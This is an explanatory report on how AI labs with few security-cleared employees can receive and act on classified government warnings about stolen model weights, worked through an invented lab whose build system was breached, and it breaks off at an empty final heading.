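# Acting on classified intrusion warnings in AI companies where few staff hold clearances

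## What a classified intrusion warning is and how one reaches an AI company

A classified intrusion warning is a message from a government agency telling a company that someone has broken into its systems or is trying to. Only certain people may lawfully receive it. Defense contractors have long experience with such warnings, but AI companies have much less. Most AI companies began as commercial software firms or research groups, and few of their employees had any reason to seek a security clearance. An agency that learns of a theft from one of these companies may therefore be able to tell only a handful of people there, who then have to get the problem fixed without explaining to their colleagues what went wrong.

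The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model means adjusting those numbers for months on very expensive hardware, and the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the company's monitoring and train it further for purposes the company would refuse. Running it takes many chips, though far fewer than training did. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, judged that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and rapidly adapt them to its own ends. It also thought even developing the option to secure some weights against state attackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model while many untrusted users are querying it.

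When a thief copies a model's weights, the original files stay in place and the model works as it did before. The company has to detect the theft from traces the intruder left in its records, such as a login at an odd hour, a large transfer to an unfamiliar address, or an altered program. A competent intelligence service tries to leave few traces and to make those look routine.

The theft is harder to hide on the thieves' side. They have to store the copy somewhere, find people to run it, and report the success to their superiors. An agency that reads their messages, or has an informant among them, may learn of the theft even when the victim's own monitoring misses it. Agencies sometimes know what an attacker is after. The Washington Times (2024) covered a conference at which Jami Wise, deputy chief of the China Strategy Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic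 eavesdropping and code-breaking, described one such case. NSA knew that attackers were targeting a specific capability that one of its partner companies offered. It obtained one of the devices for its own experts to examine, and worked with four industry partners to limit the damage.

This vantage point is also why a warning can contain so little detail. An agency that watches the thief knows what the thief has and perhaps what the thief has boasted about, but it may not know which of the victim's servers the files came from or when the thief took them.

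### Why the agency cannot simply tell everyone

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its release would damage national security. The United States has three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

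In an intrusion warning, the fact of the theft may be less sensitive than how the agency learned of it. Intelligence officials speak of protecting "sources and methods", meaning the people and techniques that produced the intelligence. Suppose only six people in a foreign service know about a stolen model. If the victim suddenly acts as though it knows too, those six come under suspicion, or the service replaces the phones they were using. CSET argues for more sharing with AI companies but accepts that, for this reason, some intelligence may be too sensitive to pass on. It points out that agencies can still share general security practices from their own facilities, which is useful to a company planning its defenses but not much help to one that needs to know about a particular break-in.

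A personal clearance is a government finding that a particular person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The holder also needs an official reason to see any particular information at that level, a requirement known as need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave Fortune (2026) the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who has no need to read what covert sources report about China. The same requirement can prevent one cleared executive from sharing classified information with another at the same company.

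### The worked case

The company and the theft in this example are invented. The company is an AI lab with 3,000 employees, 12 of whom hold clearances, including the security chief. The figure of 12 is an assumption, not an estimate for any real lab. The lab has no secure room (a room the government has accredited for classified conversation), so agencies have to brief the security chief on government premises.

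At that meeting, officials tell the security chief that a foreign intelligence service probably has a copy of the lab's newest weights, and that it got in through the software build system. The security chief is not allowed to repeat any of this to uncleared staff.

A build system is the set of machines that tests the code engineers write and turns it into the programs the company runs. It is an attractive entry point because other machines accept its output with few checks. An intruder who controls it can add a few lines of code to software that the company will then install on its own machines, including the servers that store the weights.

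The security chief now knows roughly where the weakness is but cannot tell the 2,988 people without clearances, who include most, perhaps all, of the engineers who run the build system. The "probably" in the warning might mean that an informant saw the files, or that an analyst inferred something from a few overheard remarks. The officials have not said whether the intruder is still inside. If so, each day of delay may let the intruder steal the lab's next model as well. If the intruder left months ago, a hurried repair gains little and may reveal to the foreign service that somebody has been watching it.

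### The official channel in 2026

An agency delivering such a warning in December 2026 would be acting under a fairly new policy. In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Most of it concerns how the government buys and uses AI, but Section 4(c) is about protecting the companies that make it. That section gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. NSA's director was to do this through the agency's AI Security Center.

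Such partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, which is what the warning in the worked case would be. They may also include help with vetting personnel, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, joint security research, better protection of data centers, and technical support of the kind that defense contractors receive. For the invented lab, the help with vetting could matter nearly as much as the intelligence, since it might tell the company which of its engineers it can safely trust with sensitive work. But vetting is not clearance. The public text of the memorandum has no provision for giving clearances to lab employees, and none for telling uncleared people what they need to know in an emergency. (A classified annex was due within 90 days, and it may go further.)

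The arrangement is voluntary for the company and gives it no rights. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court under its closing provisions, so a lab that later learns that an agency withheld news of a theft could not sue under section 4(c). The policy also does not specify which agency will contact the company. Four officials share the task, and their agencies must coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

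Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system on which the military depends. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat-intelligence sharing, and must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep warning a lab whose contracts it was otherwise ending, but the warnings would depend on a temporary exception that a senior official had to sign and defend. It is less clear from the text whether an agency would need an exception to pass on a single warning with no contract involved.

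The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, and there is little public evidence of what the agencies did in that time. NSA has renamed its center the *Super Intelligence Security Center* in its public material ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The center's page has a good deal about partnership with industry but no announcement of a partnership under section 4(c). It also describes the center's purpose as promoting security in national security systems and among defense contractors, which only partly fits a commercial lab. The agencies may still have met the deadline, since they could have signed agreements without publishing them.

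On September 8, before the deadline, the NSA joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a public advisory about Chinese companies that were distilling American models, according to an NSA notice. Distillation means putting huge numbers of questions to a strong model and training a weaker one on the answers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Section 4(c) of the memorandum names distillation, so the advisory fits that section's purpose, although the NSA notice does not mention the memorandum.

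Distillation differs from the worked case, however. The attacker copies the model through the company's own public service, which leaves a record, and never takes the weights. Lawfare noted, for instance, that Google could cite an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. When victims have their own evidence, officials can publish a warning with less fear of exposing an informant. The security chief in the worked case has no such evidence yet.

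### Other contacts between the agencies and the labs

Officials and lab staff already talk a good deal outside section 4(c). An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their newest models, with NSA in a central role (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the testing. Four labs also have Pentagon agreements with a clause on two-way exchange of data and expertise, according to The Intercept (2026).

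These contacts can stay secret for a long time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that this stayed secret for months. The companies were telling NSA about research rather than receiving a warning about a break-in, but the case shows that a few people at each company could discuss a sensitive matter with the agency without the rest of the industry hearing of it.

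On December 8, NSA said publicly that it was working with the labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The statement is the plainest official confirmation so far of such a defensive effort, but it is short and names no company or intrusion. NSA issued it while responding to press reports that it wanted to restrict the labs' research on cryptography. The rules under consideration included a requirement that people doing sensitive AI-driven work on cryptography hold government clearances, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Such a rule would increase the number of cleared people at a lab, but the increase would be among mathematicians, and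 the worked case needs people who understand the build system.

The same day, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis with leading American AI companies. The Post calls this a significant shift in practice, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The briefings concern China's AI work, and they appear to break with a long-standing policy that spy agencies don't give American firms foreign trade secrets for a competitive edge.

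These briefings differ from the channel in the worked case, though they suggest that some people at the leading labs can already receive top-secret material, through either ordinary clearances or some special permission. A briefing on a rival's progress requires no urgent action, so an executive can adjust a few plans and keep quiet, whereas a warning about the company's own build system is useless unless somebody changes that system. The objection about trade secrets hardly applies to an intrusion warning, because an agency that tells a company its own property was stolen reveals no foreign firm's secrets.

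### Who at the labs would recognize such a warning

AI labs have been recruiting people with backgrounds in US intelligence and law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Its global head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

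A security chief with that background would know how much weight to put on an official's "probably" and which questions the official might be able to answer. But past service does not prove that someone holds a current clearance, and the reporting does not give the number of people at either company who hold one. Much of the effort it describes is also aimed at spies who try to get hired or walk into the offices. Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to do so, and OpenAI has put turnstiles in its offices. Neither vetting nor turnstiles would stop an outsider who had already got into the build system over the network.

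None of these public accounts from 2026 describes a classified warning to an AI company that someone had stolen its weights. The September advisory is public and deals with distillation, the CIA briefings deal with China's progress, and NSA's statement covers targeting but not whether anyone succeeded. The lack of a public account is weak evidence that no such warning has been given, because a company that received one on the terms of the worked case could not announce it, and the agency that gave it would have good reason to keep it secret.

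## Cleared people, cleared companies and secure rooms

Whether classified information can reach an AI company depends on three separate permissions. A personal clearance covers one person. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information, and despite its name it has little to do with buildings. Accreditation covers a particular room. The government grants each on its own terms, and news stories about a "cleared" company often leave it unclear which one the company has.

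The lab in the worked case has only personal clearances. Suppose various agencies sponsored its 12 cleared employees one at a time to consult them.

In the worked case, officials brief the security chief as an individual, and the lab is not a party to the arrangement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may have access to classified information until the government has cleared the company. But that rule is part of the National Industrial Security Program, through which agencies release classified information to companies, mostly for government work. The program's manual, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), leaves agencies free to give access to "any individual designated by them" under other authorities,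 and the officials are using that freedom.

This gets the warning to one person at the lab and few others. The security chief can listen, ask questions, and discuss the answers on government premises with any other cleared employee the agency has agreed to include. But they can't bring a document back to the lab or hold a meeting about the warning in its offices, even with a colleague who attended the same briefing. The lab also can't put its build engineers forward for clearances in the ordinary way, because only companies in the program or entering it can make those requests.

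### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under section 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a government contracting office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.

An intrusion warning fits this program awkwardly, because the program exists to protect the government's secrets while companies work with them, whereas the lab wants a secret to protect its own property. However, the Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), which binds the agencies that run the program, defines a qualifying agreement very broadly and includes memoranda of understanding. A partnership signed under section 4(c) of the White House memorandum could therefore probably count, if one of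 the agencies were willing to act as sponsor.

A sponsor that needs a clearance quickly could ask for a limited facility clearance, which covers a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or "circumstance". The sponsoring agency has to describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The government will then confirm the clearance only to that agency, so a limited clearance sponsored by NSA would not help the FBI. The company must still meet the program's other requirements, which take most of the time.

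Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the company needs a senior management official, a facility security officer who directs the protection of classified information, and an official responsible for insider threats. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. Except in unusual cases, they must all be US citizens, and they need clearances at the same level as the company's.

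At a corporation, the senior management official is typically the chief executive or president, according to *The Facility Clearance Process*, a briefing by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that handles most of this work. The chair of the board also needs a clearance. The board can exclude other directors from this requirement by formally resolving that they will not receive classified information and are in no position to harm classified work.

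The senior management official must "make decisions based on classified threat reporting" and may not hand accountability for the facility to a subordinate. A company with a facility clearance therefore has a natural person to receive an intrusion warning, and that person can order almost any repair. The invented lab's 12 cleared employees, however, might not include anyone who can overrule the head of engineering.

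### Foreign owners and investors

The government also examines whether foreign interests own the company or could influence it, and the company fills in a questionnaire about its foreign ties. Under section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the test is whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage classified work. Loans and foreign income can matter as well as shares. Reviewers also consider the record of espionage against American targets.

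The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

- If the investor has too few votes to put anyone on the board and no right to a seat, a board resolution may be enough. The board names the investor and certifies that it can be kept away from classified information.
- If the investor is entitled to a seat but does not control the company, the two sides may use a security control agreement. At least one outside director must then be a cleared US citizen.
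- If a foreign owner effectively controls the company, a special security agreement may be adequate. For Top Secret and some other categories, the government must also find that access is consistent with national security interests. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has to concur where the most sensitive intelligence is involved.

If a foreign sovereign wealth fund owned 4% of the invented lab, with no board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. Timing matters more, because a company that already has a facility clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith. A company seeking its first clearance gets no access until the remedy is in place, so a lab that starts the process only after a warning will have to wait.

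A cleared company may still not be allowed to keep classified documents. The Information Security Oversight Office directive treats access and possession separately, and a company needs a further approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. Until it has that approval, its cleared employees have to read classified documents elsewhere.

### How long it takes and what it costs

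The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorships a year and rejects half of them. It also rejects more than 70% of companies' document packages. Yet it issues about 1,200 facility clearances a year, roughly the number of sponsorships it accepts, so most of the rejected packages must succeed after correction, and some of the delay must come from companies' own paperwork. The agency classes about 80% of cases as "non complex". A lab with foreign investors and an unusual governing structure would probably fall in the other 20%.

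The briefing does not include an average processing time. A first facility clearance usually takes months, largely because investigators must check the backgrounds of the company's leaders. The government may grant the company an interim clearance at its sole discretion. It may also give individuals temporary eligibility for up to a year, or longer with special approval, which gives some idea of how long the full process can take.

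The agency overseeing the company arranges and funds the background investigations. The company pays for locks, alarms, rooms and staff. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, for example, lists a base salary of $158,000 to $225,000. A cleared company must also accept government reviews, which a research lab might mind more than the expense. The reviews are sometimes unannounced, and inspectors may examine any area under the company's control.

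A lab cannot clear a hundred build engineers in case a warning arrives, because government reviewers check that a company limits access to the minimum number of employees its classified contracts require. The government may also end the company's facility clearance once it no longer needs classified information.

### The separate route for critical infrastructure

Power companies and banks may need classified warnings without having a classified contract. President Obama signed three executive orders that created a way for them to receive these warnings. Order 13549, in 2010, set up a program for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector staff, and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Order 13636, in 2013, instructed the department to speed up clearances for employees of critical infrastructure owners and operators. Order 13691, in 2015, made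 the department one of the agencies that oversee the industrial security program, so that it could share classified information about cyber threats with such companies.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) describes in detail how the clearances worked in their early years. A department official nominated a candidate, who had to be a leader in an infrastructure sector, a subject matter expert, or an owner, operator or senior corporate official "with the authority to effectuate change". The candidate first filled in a short form, with a justification for needing access, and gave more sensitive personal details only if the department approved the form. The department could then grant an interim clearance after initial checks, such as an FBI fingerprint check, while the full investigation continued.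 Authority to make changes is a sensible criterion for intrusion warnings because it favors people who can get a weakness fixed over people who happen to work on a classified contract.

Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 32.117.22 DHS CCIPP*, the department also takes over much of the administration, with responsibilities similar to those of a company's facility security officer. The company still designates a cleared point of contact, and an executive signs a security agreement with the department. This takes much less work than building a security office from nothing. But Order 13549 limits access to the Secret level unless the sponsoring agency decides that a particular case requires more, and a report from inside a foreign intelligence service would often be Top Secret.

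It is uncertain whether an AI developer qualifies. The Information Security Oversight Office directive defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that incapacitating or destroying them would have a debilitating effect. A large lab could argue that its service meets this definition because hospitals, banks and government offices now depend on it. The lab would have to qualify through its service even though it needs warnings about theft of its weights, because copying the weights would not incapacitate anything.

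The older lists also leave it unclear whether AI labs count as critical infrastructure. The program relies on a 2013 presidential directive that names 16 sectors. Information technology is one of them, but AI is not a sector of its own. Order 13636 also kept commercial information technology products off the government's list of infrastructure at greatest risk, though a company can be critical infrastructure without being on that list. The subject matter expert category might be the easiest route into the program, since the department could clear a lab's security chief without deciding whether the lab is critical infrastructure. No leading AI lab appears to have announced that it takes part in the program.

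### One-time read-ins and non-citizens

The security chief may want someone without a clearance to hear the warning, such as the engineer who leads the build team. A full clearance investigation would take too long, but the agency can instead grant a one-time read-in, which temporarily allows an uncleared person to hear specific classified information.

The agency has more than one legal basis for this. It can designate an individual under the authorities outside the industrial program, as it did with the security chief. It may also be able to arrange temporary eligibility if nothing in the person's record counts against it. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classified information, also allows an agency head to make emergency disclosures to people who are not otherwise eligible, if lives are in imminent danger or the defense of the homeland requires it. It is unclear whether the theft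 of model weights meets that standard. A lawyer could argue that a copied file poses no imminent threat to life, but another could argue that responding to a foreign military's possession of the model counts as defense of the homeland.

The engineer would go through whatever quick checks the agency wanted, sign a nondisclosure agreement and hear the warning in a secure room. The information would stay classified, and the engineer would go back to work with a lasting duty to keep it secret but no general clearance. The security chief can only request this arrangement, because the agency decides whether to allow it.

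If the engineer is not a US citizen, the agency has far fewer options. Companies in the industrial program must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need classified access. The Code of Federal Regulations allows an exception, called a limited access authorization, for someone with unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, when no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. This authorization does not cover Top Secret information or intelligence information of any level, so it would not normally cover a warning from an intelligence agency. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary eligibility under the program. The agency could still designate the engineer under its other authorities, but it would first have to decide that it was willing to reveal the information to a citizen of the engineer's country.

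These limits matter a great deal in AI. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to CSET figures in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Not all of them are barred from clearances, since many have become citizens and some are Americans who studied abroad. The figure also covers researchers, not the people who run build systems, and the labs do not publish figures for their own staff.

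Anthropic briefly faced similar limits in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told it that it needed a license to release two of its models to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Export controls and clearances are different systems, and permanent residents count as foreigners only for clearances. An engineer with a green card may therefore have full control of a lab's build system but be ineligible to receive a classified warning that someone has broken into it.

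### The secure room

If the warning in the worked case came from intercepted messages, it would probably be sensitive compartmented information. People with access to it may read or discuss it only in a SCIF, a room built and accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 705. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive in 2010, and detailed technical standards go with it. Ordinary Secret information needs less protection, and a cleared company with the right approvals can keep it in an approved safe.

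A SCIF begins with an agency that needs one. An accrediting official approves the concept and a construction security plan before the builders start, then has the finished room checked against the standards. The walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, above any hanging tiles. Someone outside may hear loud speech faintly but should not be able to make out the words. Air ducts larger than 96 square inches need bars or another barrier. The room has alarms and an approved lock, and specialists consider whether its equipment could leak readable electronic signals.

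Visitors normally leave phones, smart watches and laptops outside the room. A computer may handle classified information there only if the government has authorized it. Notes about the warning are classified, so the security chief has to leave them behind or have them sent to another approved place. The lab has no approved place, so the security chief has to rely on memory after leaving.

AI companies have also closed off parts of their buildings, but for different reasons. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces". These barriers may do a lot to protect the companies' own secrets, but they do not make a room a SCIF. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which shows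 why the government would want to inspect a room before accepting it as a SCIF.

The warning is inside the secure room, but the lab's logs are outside it. Suppose the officials show the security chief an internet address that the intruder used. The obvious way to check the warning is to search the logs for that address. But if the address is classified, the security chief is not allowed to run the search, because typing the address into the search box would put classified information on an unclassified system. Uncleared administrators could see the query, and so could the intruder, if the intruder is still there.

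Information can enter the secure room more easily than it can leave. The security chief can bring in a printed network diagram or a list of recent changes to the build system, and the officials can study it with the warning in mind. Logs are harder to bring in, because a build system at a company of 3,000 people may produce many millions of lines a day. A classified computer cannot simply connect to the lab's network, and a drive plugged into a classified computer does not normally leave the room again. The lab could give the agency a copy of its logs to search on government machines. That would keep the address secret, but the lab's lawyers would want to know why the government needed so much company data.

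A lab without its own SCIF has to borrow one. An FBI field office is an obvious choice, and a nearby defense contractor may have a room it can share if the agency that accredited the room agrees. Someone has to confirm each visitor's clearance in advance, and on government premises visitors follow the host's rules. Borrowing a room is workable for a single briefing but much worse for an investigation, where each answer tends to raise another question. If an engineer mentions that a build server restarted at 3 a.m., the security chief can't call the agency on an ordinary phone to ask whether the time matches, and has to wait until the next appointment.

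### Clearances and secure rooms at AI companies

The public evidence about particular labs comes largely from job advertisements. This is partly because section 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars a company from using its facility clearance for advertising or promotion but allows it to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance.

Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that its program is young. In early 2025 the company advertised for a *Head of Public Sector Security* to set up security for its government work. In another advertisement, it sought a facility security officer to support its work with agencies on testing models for chemical, biological, nuclear and other national security risks. By August 2026 it had a team that "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances", according to its advertisement for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist*. The new hire would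 be only the second person to join that team since the program began.

The advertisement came after a serious break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. A facility clearance depends on a continuing government need, so a contract dispute could in principle also end a company's access to classified warnings. The advertisement suggests that Anthropic still had its clearances two months later, and it describes work on contracts with both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

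OpenAI's program looks more ambitious on paper. The senior manager in its advertisement will oversee the "establishment, accreditation, operation, modification" of SCIFs. This is good evidence that the company runs such rooms or is setting them up, but it doesn't show how many. Cleared OpenAI staff also work under the company's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop", and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* described them as working alongside government staff.

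At both companies, the stated purpose is classified work for the government. The team in OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* advertisement ensures employees have the clearances needed "to support classified programs", and the Anthropic team supports classified contracts. None of these advertisements mentions protecting the company's own weights. Some cleared employees may also do that, and a sensible company would want a few who did. But a lab could have dozens of cleared people helping the military use its models and still have nobody with a clearance who understands its build system.

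Corporate structure can widen the gap. When a subsidiary does all the classified work, the government may clear the subsidiary and formally exclude the parent, even if the parent holds the weights. People may also confuse approval of a product with clearance of a company's staff. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, could deploy AI on its classified networks. The announcement concerned the systems the military may use and does not establish whether the engineers who protect the original weights hold clearances.

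Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain draws similar distinctions. UK Security Vetting investigates individuals, usually for Security Check clearance or the more intrusive Developed Vetting. A company that will hold Secret material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, and it also needs a sponsor. Citizenship is less of a barrier than in the United States because British vetting depends heavily on how long a person has lived in the country. Some posts, however, are open only to British nationals. A warning would probably reach DeepMind through the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. If the intelligence came from an American agency, that agency would first have to agree to release it. American officials could also brief a cleared Google executive in the United States about a break-in in London, but the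 executive could not tell the engineers there.

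## Who inside the company may be told

The security chief in the worked case wants to repeat the warning to several people at the lab. Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in December 2009, sets three conditions for receiving classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, usually by granting a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

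The order defines need to know as "a determination within the executive branch" that someone requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer may badly need the warning and still have no need to know under the order, because no executive branch official has determined that they do.

A clearance lasts for years and covers a whole level of classification, while a need to know covers only particular information. Being senior doesn't give someone a need to know. Even former presidents would have to show one if the executive order on classified information didn't let agencies waive the requirement. It also isn't enough that the information would be useful. An official may conclude that an engineer who could replace the build system's passwords on a plain instruction doesn't need to be told the reason.

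An engineer at a private lab who acts on an agency's warning could reasonably count as assisting in a "governmental function", because the June memorandum gave several agencies the job of helping to secure advanced AI. The phrase is an awkward fit, since a lab that repairs its own servers is doing its own work, but the definition probably won't be much of an obstacle for officials who want to brief someone there.

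### Who decides, and who else has to agree

Under the *Safeguarding* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which implement the order, agency heads make these decisions through officials they designate, based on people's roles and duties. If agencies cannot agree on whether to withhold information from someone who meets all three conditions, they refer the dispute to the Information Security Oversight Office or, for intelligence agencies, to the Director of National Intelligence, and the company has no part in that process.

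Executive Order 12968, as printed in the Federal Register (1995), seems more generous. It leaves the decision to "an authorized holder of classified information", which could describe the security chief, and the 2009 order did not revoke it. The security chief could therefore try to argue that they may choose which of the other 11 cleared employees to tell. The rules for cleared contractors use similar words, but they tie the need to know to a classified contract or program, and the invented lab has neither.

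Relying on that argument would be reckless, because the security chief has also signed the US government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312). Signers promise not to divulge classified information unless they have officially verified that the government has authorized the recipient, or have written permission from the responsible agency. The agreement covers spoken and unmarked information, so it applies to a briefing without documents. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified has to ask an authorized official before repeating it. These duties last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing.

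An official booklet posted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the agreement as a contract between the government and the cleared employee. The lab is not a party to it, so nobody at the lab can release the security chief from it.

The agency that gives the briefing may also need permission before it briefs another employee. Under the 2009 order, an agency may generally pass another agency's classified information to a "U.S. entity" without that agency's permission, as long as the recipients meet the three conditions. The order's definition of that term includes private firms only if they serve as part of the nation's critical infrastructure, and it is uncertain whether an AI lab does. The originating agency can also mark information to require its approval before anyone shares it further. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON ("originator controlled") for this, and a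 report that might expose an informant would quite likely carry it.

If an FBI warning rests on a CIA informant and the security chief asks the FBI to include one more person, the FBI may have to ask the CIA first. The Justice Department's own rules, in another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, also require that the release serve a function that benefits the federal government, that the head of the relevant office approve it, and that the department's security officer confirm the recipient is eligible.

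### The engineers

The easiest person to add is a cleared engineer who works on the lab's products for defense customers. They are already eligible and have signed the nondisclosure agreement, but they have no role in running the build system. The security chief may not tell them about the warning until an official agrees. The contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define an unauthorized person as anyone not authorized to have the specific information, so a colleague with a Top Secret clearance can still be unauthorized.

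The security chief can ask the agency to include the engineer and should give a concrete reason, for instance that someone has to work out which of the lab's records would confirm the warning. The agency will check the engineer's clearance level, and the most sensitive intelligence needs a separate approval. If the agency agrees, the security chief and the engineer can discuss the warning, but only in the secure room. The engineer still has no authority over the build system, and the people who run it may wonder why someone from another team is interested in it.

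The uncleared engineer who runs the build system has the strongest practical reason to hear the warning but meets none of the three conditions. The security chief can't tell the engineer anything classified, even to confirm a correct guess. Even an expedited background investigation generally takes 90 days, according to the Justice Department's rules for people outside both the government and the contractor program. The company can realistically ask the agency for a one-time read-in or a version of the warning that the agency is willing to release.

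Briefing the lab's head of infrastructure, who is a foreign citizen, is harder still. The usual routes for non-citizens exclude intelligence information, so the security chief would have to ask the agency that controls the information for an exceptional decision. The emergency exception might allow one, since its text refers to "an individual or individuals" and does not mention citizenship. An agency might prefer to brief a deputy who is a US citizen. The deputy would then have to change their manager's systems while hiding the reason from that manager.

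### The chief executive, the board and the lawyer

An uncleared chief executive has no right to hear the warning and cannot authorize the security chief to disclose it, even though they can dismiss the security chief for refusing. The case for briefing the chief executive depends on what the agency wants done. The security chief can probably handle a few password changes alone, but if the repair means halting a training run that costs millions of dollars a day, the agency has good reason to brief the one person who can order that.

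Before leaving the briefing, the security chief should ask the officials exactly what the chief executive may be told. The officials may allow the security chief to say that a meeting took place, or that it concerned the lab's own security, but sometimes even the fact of a briefing is classified. Asking then is much easier than having to guess when the chief executive asks questions the next morning.

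Suppose the lab is publicly traded. Its directors must oversee the company, and the company may have to tell investors about a serious break-in, but neither duty entitles a director to classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* section bars cleared contractors from disclosing such information to the public, and they need prior review before including even unclassified details of a classified contract in a report to stockholders. Those rules do not bind the invented lab, but the nondisclosure agreement restricts its security chief in much the same way.

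If only the security chief has been told of the theft, the rules on classified information do not settle whether the company "knows" about it under securities law. Lawyers for the agency and the company might disagree. The security chief can ask the agency to brief the chair or one other director, and to say in writing what the company may disclose and when. A security chief who sells shares in the company after being briefed could appear to be trading on inside information.

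A lawyer's duty of confidentiality to the company does not substitute for a clearance. Under the contractor rules, a company may not disclose classified information to a lawyer hired only to represent it in a court case unless the responsible agency specifically authorizes it. People appealing the loss of their own clearances under Justice Department rules may bring a lawyer, but the department does not have to give that lawyer access to classified information.

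The security chief can still ask the lawyer general questions, such as what the nondisclosure agreement forbids, without describing the warning. The chief can also ask the agency to approve a lawyer who already holds a clearance. The chief should probably have a separate lawyer for advice on personal liability, because the company's lawyer acts for the company and the chief would personally face the penalties for a wrongful disclosure.

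### The outside response firm

Many companies hire a specialist firm when they suspect an intrusion, and some of these firms have cleared staff because they also work for the government. A cleared contractor may share classified information with a cleared subcontractor that needs it for a classified contract. The invented lab can't use that rule because it has neither a facility clearance nor a classified contract. It can hire one of these firms, but its security chief can't pass the warning on to them.

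The security chief can ask the agency to directly brief cleared employees at an outside incident-response firm. This may be the most useful request, because the firm's people know how to investigate an intrusion, the agency may have worked with them before, and the company's own staff won't be surprised to see outside investigators looking through logs. The firm still has to keep the warning out of its ordinary tools, and it can't let its uncleared staff learn why their colleagues are looking in one place rather than another.

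The security chief should be just as careful about telling other parts of the government. Cleared contractors may not give one agency's classified information to another agency unless the first agency has specifically authorized it. A security chief who heard the warning from NSA should ask NSA before discussing it with a trusted contact at the FBI.

### Machines

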